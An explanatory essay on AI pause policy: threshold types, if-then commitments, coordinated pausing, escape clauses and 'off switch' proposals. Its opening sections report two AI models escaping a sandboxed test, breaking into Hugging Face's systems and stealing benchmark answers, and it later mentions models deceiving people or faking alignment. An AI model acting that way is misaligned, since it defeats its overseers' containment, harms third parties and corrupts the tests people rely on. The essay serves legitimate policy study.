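# Pausing advanced AI at a danger threshold: whether the threshold can be identified in time, and whether promises to stop can be trusted

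## What it means to pause AI at a threshold

Pausing AI at a threshold means that developers keep building more capable models until AI reaches a level of danger named in advance, then either stop or continue only with stronger safeguards. Someone must decide when AI has reached that level, and it is uncertain whether they will then act. At present, the decision rests mostly with the companies that build the models. They make it through safety frameworks, which are published policies that state a company's thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management of this kind remained voluntary.

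Waiting for a threshold appeals to people because it seems to resolve what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI grows more capable quickly, while evidence about its risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. With a threshold, the government would decide now what counts as proof and take precautions only once it had that proof.

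In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased research system, broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI has promised that if a model reaches "critical", the top risk tier in its safety framework, it will halt development until stronger controls are in place. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside safety experts thought the episode may have crossed into that tier. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, but it deactivated and encrypted the research system and restricted its own researchers' access to it. Although the threshold was written down, OpenAI was responsible both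 for deciding whether it had been crossed and for stopping if it had.

### Pause, pacing and shutdown

A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing AI models above some level, by one developer or by many. Pacing limits how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. A shutdown withdraws or switches off a model that is already running. OpenAI shut down its research system, and in the same summer Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI also delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 under government pressure. That was closer to a pause, but it applied only to release. By Nolan's account, none of these measures affected training.

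The choice of word matters politically. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement about the tools for pacing AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that it succeeded partly because it avoided the words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause.

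A halt also has to apply to a specific activity, such as training or public release. The best-known proposal, an open letter of March 2023, would have stopped the training of models larger than GPT-4 but not other AI research or products already on the market, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). A halt on public release keeps a model away from outside users who might misuse it, but the company can still run the model internally. Such a halt would not have covered OpenAI's research system, an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

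Internal use matters more as companies use their models to build the next ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company in that position could stop every release and still develop AI faster. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. But the law separately requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, and to send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks, by default every three months.

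A pause can cover one company, the whole industry, or several countries. One company can halt on its own authority, but its competitors can then overtake it. Experts told Nolan that for this reason no company can credibly slow down alone. An industry-wide halt needs an agreement or a law, and one OpenAI signatory of the July statement pointed out that an agreement among competitors may conflict with antitrust rules. An international halt needs governments to take part as well. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, argued that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

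### Three kinds of threshold

A training compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law covers models above 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 pose "systemic risk". A developer can calculate the number before training begins, so the Californian law also covers developers who only intend to use that much. The main weakness of this measure is that computing power is only a proxy for danger. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold while large harmless ones exceed it. The number also goes out of date quickly. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that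 hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, recommends using compute only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. Under an example in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a model crosses the threshold if it gives people with little scientific expertise significant help in obtaining, making or using biological threats, beyond what other resources already offer them. Most company frameworks rely on thresholds of this kind. Their weakness is that the danger from a capability also depends on who can use the model and what protections surround it. "Significant help" also cannot be measured directly.

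Some writers reserve the term "red line" for a stricter kind of threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined a capability threshold for its respondents as one that takes account of safeguards, and a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A developer that crosses an ordinary capability threshold can therefore carry on once it has added enough protection, but no amount of protection would allow it to carry on past a red line.

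A risk threshold limits the estimated probability of a harm of a given severity. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have long records of failures that engineers understand. AI has no such record, and Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, observed that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to produce a very broad plausible range instead of a line. California's law defines the severity of a "catastrophic risk" as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, but it describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material". This gap need not be permanent. At a discussion linked to the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, described in *Risk thresholds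 for frontier AI*, some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

The closer a threshold is to actual harm, the harder it is to measure, and companies have mostly settled on capability as a compromise. Experts are more divided. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 of them on 98 statements. One of the most divisive was that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses, and about 22% neither agreed nor disagreed. In an earlier survey of 51 experts, which *Coordinated Pausing* cites, 93% agreed that labs should pause if tests detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. The samples differ, so the results are only loosely comparable. The word "sufficiently" in the earlier question also assumes that someone has already identified the threshold.

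The larger survey's results were clearer on who should set the thresholds. On a scale from −2 to +2, the statement that AI companies alone should set them scored −1.43, the lowest of all the statements, and the statement that governments alone should do so scored −0.42. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the most support, at 1.56. California's law nonetheless leaves each developer to define its own thresholds.

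### What a scheduled precaution needs

A postponed precaution depends on four things. Someone must set the threshold early enough for the safeguards to be ready when it is crossed, because defences against biological or cyber misuse can take a long time to build. Under the EU code, signatories are meant to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have reached. A test must detect the crossing. The party that made the promise must then act on it, quite possibly when its newest model is also its most valuable. Rivals must do the same, or another company will build the dangerous model anyway.

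The plan fails if any one of these fails. If, purely for illustration, each had an independent four-in-five chance of holding, all four would hold only about two times in five. In practice they are not independent. An unclear test lets a reluctant company decide that it has not crossed the line, and a company that expects its rivals to carry on has a reason to do so. In the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI had a written threshold but no outside judge to settle whether it had been crossed.

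### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months while labs and independent experts wrote shared safety protocols. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter did not tie the pause to any particular dangerous ability. When critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute suggested a limit on training compute. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, when the six months ended and the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*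 (2023).

Meanwhile, companies began making conditional promises to pause. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the letter's six months ended. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the policy's central commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed before the end of the year. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu agreed to publish frameworks of their own. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text kept by the policy archive AGORA, includes a promise that, in the extreme case, the companies would not develop or deploy a model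 at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

Legal requirements followed. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The standard way to comply is through a voluntary code, and companies that sign its safety chapter commit to adopting a framework. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and since January 2026 the law has required large developers to publish and follow a framework. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Of the three states, only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

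Anthropic loosened its own framework just as legislators were making frameworks compulsory. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The pledge had never been absolute. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay published the same day, Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, the first leading lab to do so, according to Axios. The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build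 the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

### Four positions

People who accept that AI could become too dangerous to develop further still disagree about which parts of the plan can work. Defenders of if-then commitments want developers to promise particular safeguards at particular capability levels, so that precautions are required only when tests show a need for them. Others would stop before anyone has identified a threshold, and more than 134,000 people have signed a 2025 statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Opponents of binding promises, including some at companies that made them, reply that a careful developer who stops alone lets less careful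 ones take the lead. Still others would limit the speed of all the leading developers together. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked the labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and to let third parties verify it.

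## The case for promising safeguards at set capability levels

An if-then commitment is a promise that "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place, or we delay". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the original proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, in September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. METR asked each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and later joined Anthropic, explained it to a wider audience in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

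The main argument for these promises is political, because people can accept them even if they disagree sharply about whether dangerous AI is close. Most other proposals for controlling it require one side to give way. Suppose a company promises safeguards for any model that could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. Someone who expects such a model next year will think the promise forces the company to adopt expensive safeguards very soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away will expect the company to run some tests, find no such capability and carry on. They only have to agree that the model would be dangerous if it existed. METR had both groups in mind, including people who wanted a moratorium on AI development.

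An if-then commitment also delays the burden of strong safeguards until there is a reason for them. Anthropic's chief executive gave a related reason for the company's policy in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, delivered in the UK, saying that the general trend of improvement is predictable but the arrival of a particular skill is not (Amodei, 2023). Tying a pause to an ability lets its timing follow the technology's progress, whereas a fixed date would probably be too early or too late.

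The promise can change a company's behavior long before any model reaches the threshold. If managers expect a dangerous model in two years, they can work out how many security engineers to hire now. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level. And if companies can sell powerful models only with strong protections, they have a commercial reason to improve them.

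Paul Christiano, who supplied much of the design of METR's proposal, guessed in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that very good policies, properly carried out, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. The figure was a personal judgement, not based on data. He thought strong signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a disaster, leaving time to add protections or pause. He also thought a lasting, enforced global pause, including limits on new computing hardware, would reduce the risk further. But he considered such a pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and he expected if-then commitments to deliver most of the benefit with burdens that more people would accept.

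### From a threat to a rule

A developer setting a threshold starts with a specific account of how people would get hurt. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's main example, the attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise and no expert adviser. Few people have the skills to make biological weapons, and very few of those want to. According to one estimate given to the US Congress, about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome. A model that could give expert advice would let many more people try. The danger also depends on defences outside AI, because even expert advice might not be enough if controls on synthetic DNA were tight.

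Only some threats warrant such a promise. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also required that the safeguards be hard to build, since developers can apply easy ones right away. Fraud is a poor candidate because banks would respond to early incidents by improving their detection before losses grew too large. A biological attack offers less chance to learn from small failures, since the first successful attack could be catastrophic. Karnofsky's six candidate capabilities include advising a non-expert on biological weapons and automating AI research.

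The developer then defines the ability that would make the scenario feasible. In the primer's version, a model crosses the threshold if its advice would give the attacker a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Company policies at the time were vaguer, such as OpenAI's, which referred to "meaningfully improved assistance".

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler and two colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI described a way to choose a threshold, such as 10% rather than 1%. Society, ideally through a regulator, first decides how much risk it will accept. Analysts then map the steps from the model's ability to the harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Suppose, for illustration, that two people a year attempt an attack with a model's help, and that the help raises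 each one's chance of success by ten percentage points. Without safeguards, that means one extra successful attack every five years on average. If society will accept only one every thousand years, the safeguards have to cut the risk by a factor of 200. If twenty people try each year, the factor is 2,000.

Because nobody knows whether the right number is two or twenty, Koessler and her colleagues recommend that companies use risk estimates to inform their capability thresholds but not to determine them. They also think that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely that is. A company that ignores likelihood may set its thresholds too strictly.

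The next step is to test the model. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give amateurs a model and ask them to make and release a real weapon. Researchers could instead have participants work with a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems. They could also watch human experts advise novices, and turn the questions that come up into a quicker test for models. In 2024, most developers were using much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tests is unlikely to be a good adviser, but doing well does not show that it would be one.

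As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and the developer loses its evidence of safety. Karnofsky therefore proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For example, the model could be asked to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that succeeded might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer would have no practical way to check. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

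Because safeguards take time to build, the developer also needs a warning level below the dangerous one. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies, includes "pre-hazard thresholds" for this purpose, and stricter measures take effect once a model exceeds them. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) develops a similar idea, using weaker abilities as early signs of a dangerous one.

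In this example, the safeguards must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company needs both protections because someone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In 2024, users could still get around models' restrictions with certain patterns of dialogue, a practice known as jailbreaking, and strong security for weights could take years to build.

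The last part of the promise is a rule for delay. Under METR's version, a company that cannot stop users from getting the advice must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and stop developing other models with the same ability until its security improves. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, by METR's Chris Painter, describes the principle that a company whose safeguards are not ready halts work on more advanced capabilities until they are. METR thought the right promise for some imaginable abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, might be an indefinite pause, since adequate protection could require scientific advances whose timing cannot be planned.

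### How wide the safety margin must be

How far below the dangerous level should the warning level be? Suppose that safeguards take L months to build and check, that the developer tests every t months, and that capability doubles every D months. In the worst case, a model crosses the warning level just after a test. The developer finds out t months later, then needs another L months for the safeguards. In that time capability doubles (L + t)/D times, so the warning level must be lower than the dangerous level by a factor of

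2^((L + t)/D)

In 2025, the length of the tasks that AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months, according to *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes. With D = 7 and illustrative values of L = 9 and t = 3, the factor is about 3.3. If capability doubled about twice as fast, with D = 3.6, the factor would be about 10. If the danger began when models could complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the warning would have to come when they could complete 12-hour tasks at the slower pace, or 4-hour tasks at the faster one. METR measures mostly software tasks, so these figures are only a stand-in for progress in weapons advice.

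The result depends heavily on how long the safeguards take. If they took two years, which is plausible for security against skilled attackers, the factor at the faster pace would be about 180. The warning would have to come at tasks of around 13 minutes, which models had already mastered by 2025, so the company should have started long ago. If the safeguards take nine months (L = 9), testing every month instead of every three months lowers the factor only from 10 to about 7.

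A company can use a much narrower margin if it really will stop. If it halts as soon as a test shows that a model has crossed the warning level, and builds its safeguards during the pause, the margin has to cover only the growth in capability between tests. The factor then falls to 2^(t/D), or about 1.8 at the faster pace.

According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic's first policy was to test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level and would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Amodei said in 2023 that the available computation was growing eightfold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about ten months, and eight months could pass between tests. That would leave about two months, or less with better algorithms,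 which might have been enough to finish the testing but hardly enough to build new security. Anthropic was therefore relying mostly on its promise to pause, and a company that drops such a promise needs a far wider buffer to be equally safe.

With a tenfold margin, a company starts building expensive safeguards while its models are still well short of the dangerous level, and some of the alarms that prompt this work will be false. Sceptics could accept if-then commitments because they expected to avoid such expense, paying for little beyond testing until a real danger appeared. METR acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could be sure of designing tests that caught the early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms. Faster AI progress makes it harder to protect people in time without making developers spend money before they need to.

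### Stopping together

A company's own promise does nothing about a rival whose model is about to reach the same ability. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a failed test at one company should also stop work on similar models elsewhere. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and stops publishing related research.
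3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work once they meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released. They could not do that after publishing a model's weights, so they would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private.

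Alaga and Schuett expected the scheme to encourage companies to share what they knew about safety, because each could lose months of work if a rival's model failed a test. Researchers could also use the pause to study a model that had the dangerous ability, whereas much of the earlier safety research had been theoretical or used toy models. But a company might dishonestly trigger a pause to protect its lead or to catch up with competitors. Capabilities could also jump when the pause ended if companies had kept improving their algorithms during it.

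The proposal comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to stop development.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Why developers would pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | Their agreements with the auditor | The auditor |
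| Pausing requirements | An outside auditor | The law, enforced by a regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett preferred all the other versions to voluntary pausing, and thought that governments should eventually make pausing a legal requirement. In the meantime, they found the mutual auditor particularly promising. Under a contract between developers, a company could choose to pay the penalty instead of pausing. A shared auditor would apply the same tests to everyone and could partly monitor compliance, although companies might refuse to let an outsider make a decision that could cost them billions of dollars.

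The scheme also depends on which models count as "similar". Alaga and Schuett suggested comparing features such as size, architecture, training data and computing power, but they did not say how close the match had to be and left the definition to later research. A narrow definition would let a rival continue with a slightly different model that had the same dangerous ability, while a broad one could stop most of the industry because of a single failed test.

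### Escape clauses

Without such an arrangement, a company that keeps its promise may stop alone. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could, which might even increase the risk. It therefore suggested that companies include an escape clause that lets them drop a commitment if competitors do not keep a similar one.

Under METR's conditions, a company could continue development only if it believed that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe, and work with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself. The Carnegie Endowment primer outlined a looser clause, under which a company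 might abandon its commitments if a developer that did not follow them was close to building more capable models.

A company is most likely to use such a clause when its promise is supposed to matter. The first models to reach a dangerous threshold will probably come from leading companies, which usually have rivals close behind. If two of them each believe the other will not stop, both can invoke their clauses and continue without breaking their policies. Karnofsky hoped in 2024 that this was not imminent, because the few companies likely to build the most capable next models had all shown interest in if-then commitments. But a company interested in a commitment may still not keep it when a competitor is about to pull ahead. An early critic, Wasil, summed up the companies' message as "Let us keep scaling, and trust us to figure it out over time".

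METR's version would still constrain companies somewhat, since few would want to announce that their product development endangered the public. But it depends on the company knowing that the danger is real, and Karnofsky later wrote that the clause was based on an overestimate of how much tests would reveal.

More broadly, the proposal's supporters reply that they never expected companies to contain the risk by themselves. METR wrote in 2023 that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and were not a substitute for regulation. It wanted companies to try out tests and safeguards that governments could later make compulsory for everyone. If that happens, an escape clause does little lasting harm, because a legislature can adopt the threshold and leave out the clause. Christiano wrote that he would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had expected them to make regulation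 harder.

A commenter who replied to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that responsible scaling policies would create a perception of safety and help AI companies shape the rules meant to control them. METR revised its page on the policies in October 2023 after some readers worried that it seemed to offer them as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for a reliable global pause.

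In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had not been a core goal. He had hoped that companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own published standards, which would make the promises useful even if they were not ironclad. He was defending Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge, so he had a reason to play down pausing. METR's original page supports him on regulation but less clearly on pausing. METR listed readiness to pause among the five key components of a good policy and told readers to expect a halt if sufficiently accurate tests found dangerous capabilities, so people had good grounds for taking the promise to pause seriously.

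Governments have so far written only part of the idea into regulation. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggested in 2024 that policymakers might be able to base regulations on proven commitments in about two years. California has since made companies' own frameworks binding but has not set a common threshold.

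## The case for stopping before any threshold is identified

An if-then commitment works only if people recognise the dangerous level before AI has gone well past it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI since the 2000s, doubts they will. Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, says it is asking for "an immediate and decisive halt" to advancing general AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, also favour stopping as soon as possible, for somewhat different reasons.

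The case for stopping early combines three separate claims. People may recognise the dangerous level only after a model has passed it. Aligning much stronger AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals people intend, may take many years. And an error made late in the process may be permanent. If all three are right, a halt that comes three months too late may achieve nothing, whereas one that comes three years too soon delays AI's benefits by three years.

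### Why there may be no fire alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took this as a model of how people would respond to approaching danger from AI. He thought the students hesitated because they feared looking foolish, not because they lacked evidence. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Yudkowsky argued that no event would do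 the same for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Yudkowsky's main reason was that when a program does something that seemed to need general intelligence, it is hard to tell whether AI has advanced a long way or the task was easier than people thought. Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 mostly taught researchers that chess was easy. Yudkowsky saw more general progress in AlphaGo, the Go program, but accepted that anyone could argue the opposite. Experts can also misjudge how far away a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. People outside the leading project know even less. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) carried Yudkowsky's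 conclusion that those who wait for certainty will, at best, "not act until it's too late to help much".

One reader replied that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to, so society could pick a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI and train itself to respond to it. If-then commitments are an attempt to do that. In an early test, the Hugging Face break-in, nobody settled whether OpenAI's models had crossed the company's threshold. This is only one case, but the threshold seems not to have worked as an alarm, because people could still argue about whether it had been crossed.

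Yudkowsky's account of embarrassment has held up less well. Since the AI company employees' statement of July 2026, a researcher has little reason to fear ridicule for raising the subject. He did allow that the taboo might lift shortly before the end, so this part of his argument is hard to refute. But companies that agree the danger may be near still disagree about stopping, mainly because of competition and the benefits of AI.

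Some advocates of a halt also suspect that people move the line as AI gets closer to it. They have proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments, under which developers would act as if bound by the promises they would have made several years ago. In 2020, a cautious developer might have promised to pause if a model deceived people or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things, or come close. On this view, coming close is enough, because the purpose is to stop when a system looks potentially dangerous. These advocates therefore argue that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

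One reason to use the line people would have drawn in 2020 is that they would have drawn it before they had billions of dollars at stake. But nobody made such a promise, so whoever proposes these lines today can choose ones that AI has already crossed. Old lines can also be bad ones. A developer in 1990 might well have promised to stop when a computer beat the world chess champion, and would then have halted AI research over Deep Blue. The argument is stronger when it relies on promises that companies published, such as Anthropic's 2023 pledge.

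### Why a late error might be final

People usually make dangerous technology safe by studying its failures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that this might continue to work for many harms from AI, since humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes caused by misuse. It makes an exception for AI capable enough to disempower humanity permanently, either to stop people from building competitors or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) argues that regulators have to assess this risk in advance, because they could not learn from a failure of that kind.

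Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote for the AI Futures Project that "many years of slowdown" would be necessary to make the risk from advanced AI very small. He did not think a year or two would be enough, even with AI speeding up the safety research. His colleague Thomas Larsen, in Axios' *First look* (2026), spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so". Both estimates are judgements, and nobody has a good way to measure the remaining safety work.

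If alignment took ten years, no warning could come early enough for developers to finish it while continuing to build more capable models. With capability doubling every seven months and tests every three months, the warning level would have to be nearly 200,000 times lower than the dangerous one. This alone does not show that anyone should stop today, because a developer that could reliably halt at the threshold could do the ten years of alignment work then, with better models to study. The case for stopping now therefore depends heavily on whether people would miss the threshold, or would find it harder to stop there than now.

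There are good reasons to expect stopping to be harder later than it is now. A model that can do most human work is worth far more money than today's models, so its owner has more to lose by stopping. A model that speeds up safety research will probably speed up capabilities research too, perhaps even more, since progress in capabilities is easier to measure. It would also let a small secret team do work that once took a large laboratory, which would make a halt harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project adds that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a milestone, it may already have reached more dangerous ones. However, AI that takes many people's jobs could create far more public support for a pause than exists now.

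### Would a pause in 2023 have helped?

Holden Karnofsky and Habryka argued about the timing of a pause in 2026, after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Habryka wrote that if-then commitments had failed and that their supporters should work on slowing AI directly. Karnofsky replied that there was much less political will to slow AI than he had hoped, but that this was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. If-then commitments had at least influenced companies and legislation, including California's law and the EU code.

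Karnofsky also thought, with hindsight, that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point Anthropic's original policy implied. In his view, researchers would have lost many chances to do useful alignment work, and the pause would have prevented almost no catastrophic risk. His emphasis had changed since 2023, when he wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause backed by regulation.

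Habryka agreed that a short pause would not have achieved much by itself, but he would have supported one, mainly because it would have made later pauses much more likely. He had never thought a sudden global halt was feasible in 2023, and would have begun with gradual measures such as making developers liable for harm and restricting new data centres. Ideally, he wanted to stop at roughly the capabilities he expected in early 2027. Two years earlier, he would have guessed that these were more than three years away. Since nobody was close to arranging a global pause within a year, he concluded that the right policy was now to stop as soon as possible.

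Karnofsky has the stronger argument about 2023. AI has become much more capable since then without a catastrophe of the kind either man fears, and researchers have had far more realistic systems to study. Habryka's experience is a better argument about the present, because he had a threshold in mind and AI came close to it before anyone had prepared to stop there. Neither could show whether an early pause makes the next one easier. It might give governments practice and set a precedent, but if nothing bad happened, the public might remember it as a false alarm.

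### Building the brakes first

A government can prepare to halt AI without having decided to do so. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls this an "off switch". It would include ways to track and restrict advanced chips, legal powers to close unsafe projects, and international agreements that specify which activities must stop and how to check that they have. MIRI wants a halt, but it thinks people who disagree could still support the switch, because few would object to being able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. The same monitoring could also help against terrorists.

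Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, makes a similar case for "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He wants governments to be able to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that they need to, and he objects to a position that amounts to having no plan for that situation except to die.

The option is valuable because nobody knows when the danger will come. Suppose the brakes take three years to build and dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. A government that starts now has a 70% chance of being ready in time. If it starts in two years, the chance falls to 50%. If it waits for a warning that comes one year ahead, it will never be ready in time. Starting now can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. If the brakes cost $10 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss when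 ready in time, the chance of needing them only has to be above about 1.4%. These numbers are invented, but MIRI expects construction to take years and warns that there may be no "warning shot", an accident that alerts people before a much worse one.

Stopping may also become harder if governments wait. Advanced chips are relatively easy to control because they come from a few suppliers, but MIRI expects such controls to become much less promising if the supply chain expands. In the July 2026 version of their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues judged that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.

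Powers to slow or stop AI development carry a risk, because whoever holds them controls a very important technology. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power, especially if it allows a few approved projects to continue. This is a reason to limit these powers and divide them before an emergency, when governments would have less time to be careful.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

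In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's staff disagreed about whether to slow AI development aggressively right away. Some thought this would clearly be good, while others expected little or no benefit. The staff were confident that an aggressive slowdown would be right when AI could fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts placed between 2027 and 2030.

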